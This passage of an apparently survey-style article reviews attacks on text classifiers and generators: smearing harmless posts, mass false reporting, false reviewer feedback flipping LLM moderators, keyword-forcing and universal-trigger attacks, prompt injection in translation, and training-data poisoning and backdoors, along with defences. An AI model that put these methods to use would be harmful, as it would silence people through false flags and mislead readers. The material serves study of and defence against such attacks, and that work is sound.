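Bethany and colleagues also did not measure what simplification does to unaltered claims. They told GPT-4o to preserve the exact meaning but remove ambiguous qualifiers, and these instructions can conflict. If "The council may close the pool" becomes "The council will close the pool", a true claim may turn into a false one, and the system will wrongly reject the original.

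An operator could use a second model to compare the simplified claim with the original. In Kaliutau's tests, a short checklist of things to compare, such as negation, frequency and certainty, reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points. But the study did not test how often the checklist leads a model to reject a faithful paraphrase. The operator could also fact-check both versions and send the claim to a person if the verdicts differ.

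Simplifying the claim does not protect against planted or hidden evidence. Liu and colleagues counted 53 published attacks on fact-checking systems and found defences against only 13 of them, and only two of those 13 attacks involved tampering with the evidence.

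## Attacks that get harmless or true text flagged

Rewording a claim can make a fact-checking system reject a true statement as well as accept a false one. An attacker who wants harmless or true text flagged usually wants to silence someone. A business may want a competitor's page removed, a harasser may want to drive someone off a platform, and a government may want to suppress its critics. These attacks are harder than evasion in one respect, because people who post abuse can reword it as often as they like, but an attacker can't edit another person's post to get it flagged.

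A writer who is wrongly silenced can normally appeal, whereas readers of a hateful post that evaded the detector can only report it. But an appeal that succeeds too late does little good. According to Free Press's petition *Tell Meta*, Meta locked the No Kings coalition out of its Instagram account for several hours on October 17, 2026, during a nationwide day of action, and later blamed its automated systems. Free Press suspects political pressure, not an attack by other users, but an attacker who could cause such a mistake on the day of an event would need it to last only a few hours. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, received over 750 comments on a case about a disabled account, in addition to many earlier complaints from users who had lost access to theirs.

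### Altering the text or baiting the detector

In experiments, the same software that hides abuse can also make harmless text look abusive. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked toxicity classifiers with full access to their inner workings. One test set had 7,400 comments, of which only 583 were toxic. The attack fooled a BERT classifier on 5,026 comments, so at least 4,443 of those (88%) were harmless comments that the classifier now labeled toxic. In one example from the study, replacing "USA" with "us" made the classifier label a harmless remark about "the immigration system in the USA" as toxic.

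Outside the laboratory, the attacker would have to either trick the writer into posting a prepared text or change something else the detector considers, such as the replies or account details.

Attackers in Serbia seem to have targeted accounts this way. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage* reports that Instagram suspended more than 20 accounts of media outlets, journalists and activists between January 16 and 18 for alleged violations of its rules. In a follow-up, SHARE Foundation describes the method as targeted mass follower inflation. Someone adds large numbers of followers to an account, presumably to make it look as if the owner bought them, and leaves the posts unchanged.

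### Mass false reporting

Attackers can also use the report button. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) defines mass reporting as people working together to report an account or post "to get it incorrectly taken down". Meta had removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government, sending hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against its targets. The network mostly used real or duplicate accounts. A few months earlier, Facebook had removed a separate Vietnamese group called E47, which mobilised its members to report posts they disliked (Pearson, *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*).

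Meta has since described similar campaigns elsewhere:

- In Indonesia, it removed about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages in 2022 that had falsely reported people for hate speech, impersonation, terrorism and bullying, according to Social Media Today.
- Accounts based in Russia mass-reported people who posted news about the invasion of Ukraine, according to The Record's *Meta said it disrupted a network of fake accounts targeting Ukrainians*.
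- In Bolivia, a network linked to the government combined fake accounts with mass reporting to suppress opposition figures, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023).

Meta caught these networks, so the cases are better evidence that people try mass reporting than of how often it works. Whether more reports help the attackers depends on how the platform handles them. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept 1% of false reports and each report gets an independent review. A single report has a 1% chance of removing the post, while 300 reports have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the platform combines all reports about a post into one review, the chance stays at 1%, provided the reviewer doesn't treat the number of reports as evidence.

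Limiting how many reports each account can make won't stop an attacker who has enough accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation in Pakistan that mass-produced about 575,000 accounts. Meta lists the operation under fraud, and mass reporting is not among the report's five threat areas.

Copyright complaints are harder to check than reports of hate speech, because a reviewer can tell from a post whether it is hateful but not who took the photograph in it. In August 2026, the advocacy group Repro Uncensored said in *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* that it had confirmed dozens of cases of censorship against accounts connected with protests over a coastal development. Most appeared to involve coordinated copyright complaints, which a better hate speech detector would not have prevented. Some accounts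 received several notices within minutes, and one person who filed complaints reportedly admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down multiple accounts.

On September 4, Meta acknowledged that it had wrongly removed some of the affected accounts and said it had restored some of them, according to SafeJournalists' *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts*. SafeJournalists still considers the restrictions insufficiently explained, so it is unclear how many resulted from false complaints. CEETV reports that some users could not find a way to appeal.

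### False feedback to a review model

Some platforms let human reviewers comment on a language model's decision, after which the model decides again. This helps correct mistakes, but a dishonest reviewer can use it to reverse correct decisions. In August 2026, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, tested how easily this happens:

1. The model reads a post and labels it "hateful" or "normal".
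2. It receives the post again, along with its first answer and a message saying that a trained human annotator chose the opposite label.
3. It labels the post a second time.

The attack succeeds if a correct first answer becomes wrong. Smearing changes "normal" to "hateful". Whitewashing changes "hateful" to "normal", which makes it a form of evasion that works through the reviewer. The message could contain simple disagreement, a reason specific to the post, a shifted rule for what counts as hate speech, or both the reason and the rule. GPT-5.1 wrote the reasons, and people checked that they were relevant and plausible.

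The posts came from two datasets. The Social Bias Inference Corpus has 44,671 social media posts involving stereotypes and social biases. The Implicit Hate Corpus has 19,133 posts, with an emphasis on hate that depends on context. The table shows accuracy on the Implicit Hate Corpus before and after the combined message, which was the strongest attack overall.

| Model | Normal posts, before | Normal posts, after | Hateful posts, before | Hateful posts, after |
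|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.8% | 44.9% | 75.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 66.9% | 24.0% | 86.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.8% | 2.0% | 93.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 70.6% | 15.1% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude-4.5 | 77.6% | 21.8% | 71.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 2.9% | 88.2% | 0.7% |

For the first four models, which Lu and colleagues use in their main comparison, accuracy fell by an average of 69.7% of its starting value on normal posts and 23.1% on hateful ones. These figures are close to attack success rates, because they measure the share of correct answers that the message reversed. The gap is smaller in percentage points, with average falls of 41 on normal posts and 20 on hateful ones. Qwen3-8B lost slightly more points on hateful posts than on normal ones (37 against 34), but it had started with so few correct answers on normal posts that the message reversed nearly all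 of them.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern when the message simply disagreed, with its accuracy on the first dataset falling by 83% on hateful posts and 50% on normal ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that whether accuracy falls more on hateful or normal posts is stable for most models. GPT-5.1 is an exception, because the combined message reduced its accuracy more on normal posts in the implicit-hate dataset (42% against 20%) but more on hateful posts in the other (28% against 22%). An operator should therefore measure the loss on both hateful and normal posts like those it moderates.

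Overall accuracy can hide such differences. Under the combined attack on the first dataset, the smallest of three Qwen3.5 models kept the highest accuracy, at 43%, while the largest kept 20%. But the smallest model classified 80% of the hateful posts correctly and only 5% of the normal ones, so it was labeling nearly everything hateful.

Ignoring reviewers altogether would also have a drawback, because correct feedback raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, averaged over two of the smaller models, both datasets and all four kinds of message. On the same average, false feedback lowered accuracy by 26 points. If every post received feedback, it would raise accuracy overall as long as less than about 36% of it was false.

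An attacker would have to bribe a reviewer, take over a reviewer's account, or find a system that passes user complaints to the model as if they came from reviewers. Every message in the study was written as if by a trained annotator, so the same arguments might be less persuasive from an anonymous user.

#### How far defences helped

Lu and colleagues tried three defences that need no further training. The first adds a second reviewer's message that argues for the correct label and appears before the false message. The other two ask the model to decide again after the attack, either by rechecking its answer or by ignoring the annotator's opinion. The table shows accuracy on the first dataset under the combined attack.

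| Condition | Qwen3-8B, normal | Qwen3-8B, hateful | Gemma4-E4B, normal | Gemma4-E4B, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 66.6% | 85.2% | 91.5% | 65.0% |
| After the attack | 6.4% | 38.1% | 30.4% | 64.2% |
| Opposing reviewer added | 7.6% | 99.8% | 24.2% | 98.7% |
| Told to recheck | 21.1% | 35.4% | 35.1% | 64.8% |
| Told to set the opinion aside | 47.0% | 41.6% | 34.3% | 64.8% |

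Telling Qwen3-8B to set the opinion aside recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy it had lost on normal posts, but the same instruction hardly helped Gemma4-E4B. With an opposing reviewer, both models labelled almost every hateful post correctly, but they also called most normal posts hateful. Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy rose from 22% to 54%, yet a program that always answered "hateful" would have scored 50% in this test. In practice, an operator also doesn't know which label the opposing reviewer should support.

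Further training worked much better. After Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on examples of such feedback, the combined message lowered accuracy on normal posts by an average of 4.3%, compared with 92.5% before fine-tuning, and on hateful posts by 0.6%, compared with 59.7%. But they tested these models only with false feedback, and a model that has learned to ignore false corrections may also ignore correct ones.

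### Unequal errors across groups

A classifier may associate a group's name with toxicity if its training data contains the name mostly in abusive comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga cite earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Dixon and colleagues, on classifiers that disproportionately flag comments mentioning marginalised identities. A classifier can also associate a dialect with toxicity if the people who label the training data mistake the dialect's ordinary words for rudeness.

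Such a bias also makes smearing easier. Suppose one harmless comment scores 0.1 and another harmless comment scores 0.4 only because it mentions a minority. An alteration that adds 0.5 to the sum z raises the first score to 0.15 and the second to 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only the second comment.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the parts of a classifier that attacks exploit. BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 attention heads, components that determine how the model combines information from different words. They switched off one head at a time and retested texts on which the attack had succeeded. In classifiers trained on human-written comments, switching off a single head restored the correct label for about half of these texts in BERT and 70% in RoBERTa. It did so for only about 24% in classifiers trained on machine-written statements about minorities.

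The repair helped some groups more than others. With two heads switched off, BERT correctly labelled 50% of the altered human-written comments associated with Black people and 58% of those associated with white people. For the machine-written statements, accuracy ranged from about 10% for Chinese people to over 40% for Native Americans. Some of the most extreme results come from fewer than 30 examples.

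Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe this as unequal vulnerability, but the comparison includes only texts on which the attack had already succeeded, so it measures which groups benefit from the repair, not which are easiest to attack. The share of harmless texts in each group may explain part of the difference, because the repair works almost entirely on harmless texts that the attack got flagged.

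### The threshold trade-off

Lowering a detector's threshold makes it stricter, which makes evasion harder and smearing easier. The table shows this for an invented detector. For each type of post, the sum z is normally distributed, with a mean of 2 for harmful posts and −2 for harmless ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. An attacker can move z by 1.5 in either direction.

| Threshold | Ordinary harmful posts that pass | Altered harmful posts that pass | Ordinary harmless posts flagged | Altered harmless posts flagged |
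|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 9% | 12% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 31% | 2% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 64% | 0.2% | 9% |

Most posts on a platform are harmless and unaltered, and lowering the threshold for flagging affects them too. Suppose attackers submit 1,000 altered hateful posts among a million ordinary harmless ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 stops about 220 more of the hateful posts and flags about 102,000 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a hateful post than to flag a harmless one, and on how many ordinary hateful posts the lower threshold also catches.

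Some defences act like a change in the detector's threshold. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, adding an opposing reviewer had much the same effect as lowering the threshold, because the models called nearly everything hateful. Switching off attention heads acts like raising it. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report that switching off two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered comments by only 0.6 percentage points, but only 7.9% of the comments in that test were toxic, so accuracy could stay high even if the model missed many more of them.

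They also varied the share of toxic comments from 10% to 90%. Extending those results in a straight line to 0% and 100% suggests that the repair corrected about 97% of the false flags caused by the attack and almost none of the evasions. On unaltered comments, the repair would raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points for harmless comments but lower it by about 41 for toxic ones, so the classifier would miss far more ordinary abuse.

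## Attacks on systems that generate text

An attacker can easily define a wrong answer for a fact-checking system, which has three verdicts. This is harder for a translation system, which has no list of labels. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, it could produce about 6 × 10⁴⁴ different ten-word outputs, and several of them may be good translations of the same sentence. If an altered input changes the output from "The pool is shut" to "The baths are closed", the change misleads nobody.

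At the other extreme, an attacker could insist on one exact sentence. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, an early study of attacks on translators and summarisers, explain that this is much harder than forcing a chosen label, and that a model may be unable to produce some sentences at all. The attacker therefore has to define a behaviour, meaning a set B(x) of outputs that count as success for the input x, and then look for an altered input x′ such that

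f(x′) ∈ B(x).

For a classifier, B(x) is every label except the correct one. For a text generator, it could be every output that contains a certain insult, or every output that leaves out the last sentence. The attacker must also decide what x′ may look like. Some attacks require it to keep the meaning of x, while others allow gibberish. Li and colleagues note that the many combinations of input and output allow many behaviours.

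The harm from an attack depends largely on what it makes the system do. Researchers often measure damage to a translator with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. A lower score harms nobody by itself, but a single mistranslated phrase can do real harm. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) cites news reports that Facebook's translator turned "good morning" in an Arabic post into "attack them", and police arrested the person who had posted it. No attacker was involved, but someone who could cause such errors on purpose could do the same harm.

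### Different words and chosen words

Cheng and colleagues attacked an English-to-German translator and a model that condenses long news sentences into headlines. They had full access to both models. Their first goal was to make the model produce an output that shared no words with the original output. They succeeded for 84% to 86% of the headlines by changing two or three input words on average, and for 89% of the translations by changing 3.5 of about 11.5 words.

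These figures are a poor measure of harm. The formula behind them compares the two outputs position by position, so a word that has only moved counts as different. In one successful example, both headlines end in "the world". In another, the original headline reported that Yugoslavia's president had ordered his army back to barracks, and the new one said that NATO might not attack Kosovo. The news sentence had mentioned both, so the new headline was still accurate even though the attack had fully met its goal.

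The second behaviour is more dangerous, because the attacker chooses words that must appear in the output. The model writes its output one position at a time and gives every word in its vocabulary a score at each position. Let zₜ(k) be the score of the keyword k at position t, and let rₜ(k) be the highest score of any other word there. For a single keyword, the attack minimises

L = minₜ max{ −ε, rₜ(k) − zₜ(k) }.

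The difference rₜ(k) − zₜ(k) is how far the keyword trails the leading word at position t, and it is negative once the keyword leads. The keyword may appear anywhere, so the loss takes the minimum over t, and the attack works on the position where the keyword is closest to leading. If the keyword trails by 5, 1 and 6 points at three positions, the loss is 1, and the attack searches for input changes that close the gap at the second position. The constant ε keeps the attack from increasing the lead more than necessary.

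With several keywords, the attack adds up their losses:

L = Σₖ minₜ mₜ( max{ −ε, rₜ(k) − zₜ(k) } ).

Here mₜ leaves the value unchanged if position t is free and makes it infinite if a keyword already leads there. This prevents two keywords from competing for the same position. The full objective also penalises each changed input word. The search uses gradients and has to return to real words at every step. When Cheng and colleagues instead optimised the numbers first and converted them to words at the end, all 100 attempts failed.

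| Keywords required | Headlines: success | Words changed, of 30 | Translations: success | Words changed, of 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

In translation, getting three keywords into the output required changing nearly half the words of the average sentence. Some of the attack's successes also aren't model errors. To get "police arrest" into headlines, the attack added words for detectives and arrests to the news sentences. To get the German word for "dog" into a translation, it added "dog" to the English, so a correct translation would include the word. Cheng and colleagues checked 500 altered sentences with a sentiment classifier and found that the sentiment changed in only 2.2%, but this doesn't show that the meaning was preserved, since a sentence about food shortages and one about an arrest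 can both be negative. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) later proposed a new setting for such attacks, intended to make their results faithful.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with a sentence about a policeman who helps protesters. Changing one word of the German output would turn it into a sentence about him arresting them. Readers would be misinformed, and the policeman or the protesters could suffer. However, the experiments used randomly chosen keywords, and the attack's objective does not depend on the rest of the sentence. If the keyword were "arrested", the output "nobody was arrested" would count as a success.

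### Flipped, garbled and missing translations

Wallace, Stern and Song attacked the April 2020 versions of Google's, Bing's and Systran's English-to-German translation services. They could see only the translations, so they trained a copy of each service on that service's output, searched for attacks on the copy, and tried those attacks on the original. They estimated that the data for a copy could cost as little as $10. The copies came within 0.6 BLEU points of the originals on news text.

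The researchers defined four behaviours.

In a **targeted flip**, a small change to the input replaces one word of the translation with a chosen wrong word, which in the tests was the original's opposite. The attack succeeded on 77% to 88% of sentences for the copies, and 12% to 23% of those successes also worked on the real services, or 10% to 19% of all attempts. In one example, a small change to the temperature in a plea for help during extreme heat made the translation give a comfortable 22°C. This would hurt the person asking for help, who has no reason to alter the message, so an attacker would need some way to change it before it was translated.

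**Malicious nonsense.** The attacker starts with a threat and garbles it for as long as the translation stays the same. This reverses the usual attack, which tries to change the output. On the copies, the attack could replace some of the words in about 90% of sentences, and 11% to 18% of the results worked on the real services. A moderator who reads the original would see gibberish, while someone who presses "translate" would see the threat. The attack is therefore a form of evasion, and the person threatened is the victim. But the garbling replaced only about a third of the input, and the published example still contains recognisable pieces of the threat. The rates also come from ordinary news sentences, so they don't show how often the attack works on threats.

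An **untargeted trigger** is a fixed phrase that ruins the translation of almost any text it is appended to. Systran's translations with the phrase had a BLEU score of 5.5 when compared with its translations without it, while random additions of the same length left scores of about 60. This attack has the most dramatic effect on scores but is probably the least harmful, because readers can see that the output is nonsense and look for another translation. It matters mainly to someone who needs the translation at once.

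**Dropped ending.** A fixed phrase makes the translator leave out both the phrase and everything after it. This worked on Bing for 76 of 100 texts. For example, if a notice says that the swimming pool is open and then that the deep end has no lifeguard, the attack could remove the second sentence. The translation would still read well, so a visitor relying on it would have no sign that a warning was missing.

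In all four cases, an attacker who writes the original text could simply lie in it. Attacking the translator is worthwhile only if the original has to look innocent to somebody, such as a moderator or readers who know its language.

#### A defence against copying

Wallace and colleagues also proposed a defence that makes a service harder to copy. For each request, the service generates 100 alternative translations, discards those that differ too much from its first choice, and returns the one that would most mislead a copy in training. In a simulated test, this lowered the copy's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the service's own from 34.6 to 33.8. The share of malicious-nonsense attacks that carried over from the copy to the service fell from 38% to 27% at the loosest of three limits on how much an alternative could differ, and to 32.5% at the strictest.

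Two translators trained on separate halves of the same data already shared 11.5% of such attacks. The defence therefore removed about 20% to 40% of the advantage that attackers gained from copying, but it made translations slightly worse and required producing and comparing 100 of them. It doesn't fix the translator's weaknesses, and it doesn't help if attackers can download the model.

### A phrase that makes a language model produce racist text

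A year earlier, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, had searched for a short phrase that would make GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, write racist text whatever the user typed next. They could not demand one particular sentence, because a good language model continues the user's text in a way that fits it. Instead, they defined the behaviour through a collection of racist texts and looked for the phrase a that minimises the average of

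Σᵢ log(1 − p(yᵢ | a, u, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

over the target texts y and user inputs u. The value falls as the model gives a higher probability to each word yᵢ of a target text, so the search favours phrases that make such texts likely. Thirty short racist statements were enough as targets, and the search worked about as well when it ignored the users' inputs.

The resulting phrase is meaningless. The researchers read 100 texts that the smallest GPT-2 model produced after the phrase and judged 98 to be racial or offensive, including 63 that contained an explicitly racist statement. The phrase includes the name of a group, but that name alone led to explicit racism in only 2% of samples. Given the full phrase, a larger GPT-2 model that the search had not used produced explicit racism 58% of the time.

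Someone who enters the phrase on their own computer gets the text they wanted, which by itself hurts nobody else. The danger is greater if the phrase ends up in another person's input or the attacker publishes the results. A company whose chatbot produces such text may also lose its users' trust. Wallace and colleagues ask who is responsible when a seemingly harmless input leads to such output, but leave the question open.

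They also attacked systems that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. Adding a phrase to the passage made one system answer 32% of "why" questions with a violent statement chosen in advance. The same phrase worked on 50% of them for another system, which they had not used to find the phrase. It is much clearer how this attack could reach a victim, because an attacker can edit a web page and wait for a search engine or home assistant to use it.

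*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules detect nonsense phrases, and searches for natural-sounding ones instead. Its experiments are on sentiment classifiers, so they don't show that a natural-sounding phrase would have the same effect on a text generator.

### Current translators and summarisers

The models in these experiments are obsolete. General-purpose LLMs now translate as well as the best specialised systems, according to *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025). Attackers can also target LLMs with prompt injection, hiding an instruction to the model in the text to be translated. This is simpler than the earlier attacks because it requires no gradients and no meaningless phrase.

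*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024) compares many translation systems under these attacks. For English to Japanese, the strongest version of the attack varied by system, so an operator can't assume that its own system would pass a test because another system did.

**Toxicity added in translation.** *Omnilingual MT* (2026) measured how much toxicity four systems added when they translated ordinary text, across 207 languages. A classifier scored each original and its translation, and flagged less than 1.5% of each system's translations. This is reassuring for ordinary users, although a 1.5% rate would still mean 15,000 flagged translations per million. The study did not test resistance to attack, and the paper warns that its texts may be poorly suited to provoking added toxicity.

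**Missing content.** Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, found that inserting one word between two sentences can make a machine translator skip the second. They chose the word so that the whole text still reads naturally, unlike text containing the phrase from 2020. The attack succeeded in more than half of cases, on several specialised translators. It could hide a warning, or hide abuse from a moderator who reads posts only in translation.

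*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes attacks that alter a recording so that its translation comes close to a sentence the attacker chose. Recordings, like pictures, consist of numbers that an attacker can change slightly, so these attacks avoid the main difficulty of attacking text. They worked for every target language tested, though their success depended on the target language and hardly on the language of the recording. Such an attack could make people who follow a speech through an automatic interpreter hear a statement that the speaker never made.

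**Distorted summaries.** Changing only a person's name can make a summary biased and inaccurate, as an example in *AdvSumm* (2025) shows. This may hurt the person named even if nobody intended an attack. The paper's defence is adversarial training that teaches the summariser to withstand small changes to its internal numbers rather than to the words, because generating a complete summary for every candidate word would take too long.

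Attackers can also alter a summariser's training data, which changes how it summarises unaltered articles. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, fine-tuned nine models on six collections of documents and summaries after tampering with some of the summaries. Depending on the experiment, the altered summaries contained toxic language, reversed the sentiment of the document, changed one fact, or portrayed a demographic group unfairly. The fine-tuned models learned to produce summaries with the same flaws.

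An attack on such a summariser could harm anyone who reads its output, and the usual quality score may not reveal the problem. ROUGE, the counterpart of BLEU for summaries, counts words shared with a reference summary. If a 50-word summary names the wrong person as the culprit, 49 of its words may still match. BLEU and ROUGE can therefore misrepresent harm, since the score may fall sharply when nobody is harmed and barely change when a summary makes a false accusation.

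### Refusing, repairing and retraining

The simplest defence against prompt injection is to refuse any text that seems to contain a planted instruction, but this also blocks texts that would have caused no harm. In one test, *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave the LLM Qwen3-8B 500 texts with planted instructions and asked it to classify their sentiment. With the most basic operator instructions, the model followed the planted instruction in 178 cases and did its job correctly in the other 322, so a detector that refused all 500 texts would have blocked those 322 needlessly.

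Attackers can exploit a system's refusals. If a translation system rejects every page that contains a planted instruction, someone could prevent readers from translating a news article by posting such an instruction in its comments. The harm resembles that of smearing, because a harmless text becomes unavailable.

Qin and colleagues therefore try to predict whether the model will obey. Their defence looks at the model's attention heads just before the model begins to answer. For each head, it calculates

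ρ = I/(I + D),

where I is the attention the head gives to the operator's instructions and D is the attention it gives to the text. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, for example, ρ is 0.75. One simple classifier uses these ratios to estimate whether the text contains a planted instruction, and a second estimates whether the model will follow it. The defence refuses only if both scores are above their thresholds.

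In the test above, this reduced needless refusals from 322 to about 40 but let 8 of the 178 successful attacks through. Clearer operator instructions helped even more. With the two strictest versions, the model obeyed none of the 500 planted instructions, so every refusal would have been needless. These counts come from a sentiment task, where the correct answer is a single label. A translator or summariser has to reproduce much of the text, and may be harder to protect by instructions alone.

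The first step, detecting planted instructions, also worked for translation and summarization. The attention-based classifier had a perfect F-score of 1.00 on both. ProtectAI, a detector that uses only the text, scored 0.86 on translation and 0.50 on summarization, where the documents are longer and a planted instruction is easier to miss. But the attention method requires access to the model's inner workings, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually lack.

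To counter tampered training data, Thota and Nilizadeh first estimate how strongly each example influenced the model. They check the most influential fifth of examples for toxicity, false facts and other signs of tampering, then train the model in reverse on the suspicious ones to make it less likely to reproduce them. When a tenth of the training data had been altered, this method removed the unwanted behaviour in 85% of cases on average, and in 87% for toxic summaries. ROUGE fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

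Retraining without the altered examples removed the behaviour completely. On the smaller models, it took 18 minutes and reverse training took 14. Both repairs first require the developer to find the altered examples, which took another 14 minutes. Reverse training would save about four minutes on these models but leave roughly one case in seven unrepaired. It makes more sense for larger models, where it took about 8 minutes and retraining took several hours.

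A developer who downloads a finished summariser has no training data to inspect. For this case, Thota and Nilizadeh make small changes to the opening sentences of documents and measure how much more often the summaries leave those sentences out. The relative increase averaged 3.0 for clean models and between 8.2 and 10.9 for tampered ones, so a threshold of 7.5 separated them without error. When the attacker spread the tampering over examples with high, medium and low influence, the increase was 8.1, only slightly above the threshold. The first method also found fewer of the altered examples under this tactic, 74% instead of 90%.

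## Harmful generation behaviours that remain little studied

In their 2023 survey, Li and colleagues asked researchers to define "more realistically harmful behaviours" for attacks on text generators, and gave malicious nonsense and racist text as examples. Wallace and colleagues had demonstrated both by 2020, so Li and colleagues were in effect asking for more work of that kind. Since then, research on harmful output has focused on getting chatbots to comply with harmful requests. Much less of it concerns people who asked for nothing harmful, such as someone who trusts a translation.

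A behaviour counts as little studied here if it has only a few papers, no shared benchmark, or no measure of harm to people. Researchers can rarely follow readers to see who gets hurt, so harm counts as measured if people have checked how often a system's output would hurt or mislead a reader. The harm estimate for hateful posts needs the same kind of rate. The table shows the state of research in late 2026 and separates accidents from attacks because researchers have studied accidents more.

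| Behaviour | Research so far | Shared benchmark | Rate checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless input produces abuse | A few attacks | None known | Only for GPT-2 |
| A translator adds abuse by accident | Large studies in many languages | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker makes a system add abuse | Several attacks, mostly through training data | None known | None known |
| A translator drops a warning or reverses a meaning by accident | Tests of software that detects such errors | Yes, for single sentences | Not from these tests |
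| An attacker makes a translator do so | A few attacks | None known | None known |
| A system processes harmful text in an ordinary task | One large study | Only that study's own data | Partly |

Only accidental abuse in translations passes all three tests, so it no longer belongs on a list of neglected behaviours.

### Meaningless input that produces abuse

Later attacks can control a model's output more exactly than the phrase that made GPT-2 write racist text. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) describes gibberish prompts that make a chat model produce a specific text. In one example, the open model Vicuna responds to a string of word fragments with exactly the intended sentence about a retired footballer. The experiments used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2, and required access to the models' inner workings.

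As with the GPT-2 phrase, the main danger is that the gibberish ends up in somebody else's input, for instance in a web page that they ask a chatbot to summarise. How often it still works there, on a current model whose internals the attacker can't inspect, still needs to be measured. The success rate when the gibberish is the whole prompt is a poor guide to this.

### Abuse added to an innocent person's text

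*No Language Left Behind* (2022), which presents a translation system from Meta, uses the term "added toxicity" for abuse in a translation that is not in the original. This happens when the system mistranslates a word or adds one with no counterpart in the original.

In 2023, Instagram's translator inserted the word "terrorist" into the profiles of some users who described themselves as Palestinian. 404 Media reported that it translated a profile containing the word "Palestinian", a flag and an Arabic phrase for "praise be to God" as a sentence about "Palestinian terrorists". When the user who publicised the error removed the word and the flag, it translated the same Arabic phrase as "Thank God". Meta apologised and blamed a bug that had "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations" (Badereldin, 2023, *Instagram apologizes after 'bug' inserted 'Terrorist' in bios of some Palestinian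 users*).

Similar errors can do very different amounts of harm. BBC News' *Grandmother gets X-rated message after Apple AI fail* describes a voicemail in which a Scottish garage invited a customer to an event. Apple's transcription added a question about sex and an obscene insult. The customer was shocked, then found it funny. Being called a terrorist on one's own profile is more serious, although both would count equally in a tally of errors.

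*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) measured how often such accidents happen. The study translated over 472,000 English sentences about different groups of people into 164 languages and ran a toxicity detector on the results. Between 0% and 5% of translations contained added toxicity, depending on the language. The highest rates were mostly in languages with little training data, and human reviewers confirmed the problem in a check of eight translation directions. In 84% of the languages, toxicity was significantly correlated with an estimate of how much each translation drew on the original sentence, which suggests that some of the toxicity appears when the system stops following the original. *Seamless* (2023) extended the work to speech translation, with a second detection tool and techniques that reduce added toxicity.

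#### When somebody adds the abuse on purpose

Fewer studies examine the deliberate version, and most assume that the attacker can alter some of the training data. *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2020) tested whether a translation system would learn to put a chosen adjective in front of "immigrants". The researchers tried five flattering adjectives and five demeaning ones, such as "unskilled", using 32 altered training examples for each. Adjectives that were rare in the rest of the training data generally worked better, probably because the system learned them mainly from the altered examples.

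An attacker may not need to supply translations. Developers often machine-translate ordinary text in the target language back into the source language and train on the resulting pairs. If the machine translation drops a word, that word appears only in the target text, and the new system learns to add it. *Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021) shows that an attacker can exploit this with innocent-looking sentences, so that the new system adds chosen words around a particular name.

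Other attacks harm the speakers of one language. *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that altered data for one pair of languages can corrupt translations between another pair, and that the altered data easily passes the automatic filters developers use to collect training text. In *BadLingual* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues tampered with chatbots to make them produce inflammatory speech when a user wrote in a particular language. Users who wrote in other languages, possibly including the developers, would see nothing wrong.

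These studies count an attack as successful when the chosen words appear. None of them establishes how much altered text reaches the training data of real products, or what readers come to believe after months of reading about "unskilled immigrants". Tools for accidental toxicity may not help much, because "unskilled" and "cheap" aren't abusive words, and a toxicity detector would probably give a sentence that uses them this way a low score.

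### Missing warnings and lost negations

The Instagram and Apple errors became news because somebody saw the abuse. Dropped warnings will tend not to appear in news reports or user complaints, because users see no sign that anything is missing.

Researchers do have a shared test for detecting accidents of this kind. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) uses a 2021 competition task in which a model compares an English sentence with its German translation and decides whether the translation contains a critical error. The task has five kinds:

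- toxicity that the translation adds, removes or mistranslates;
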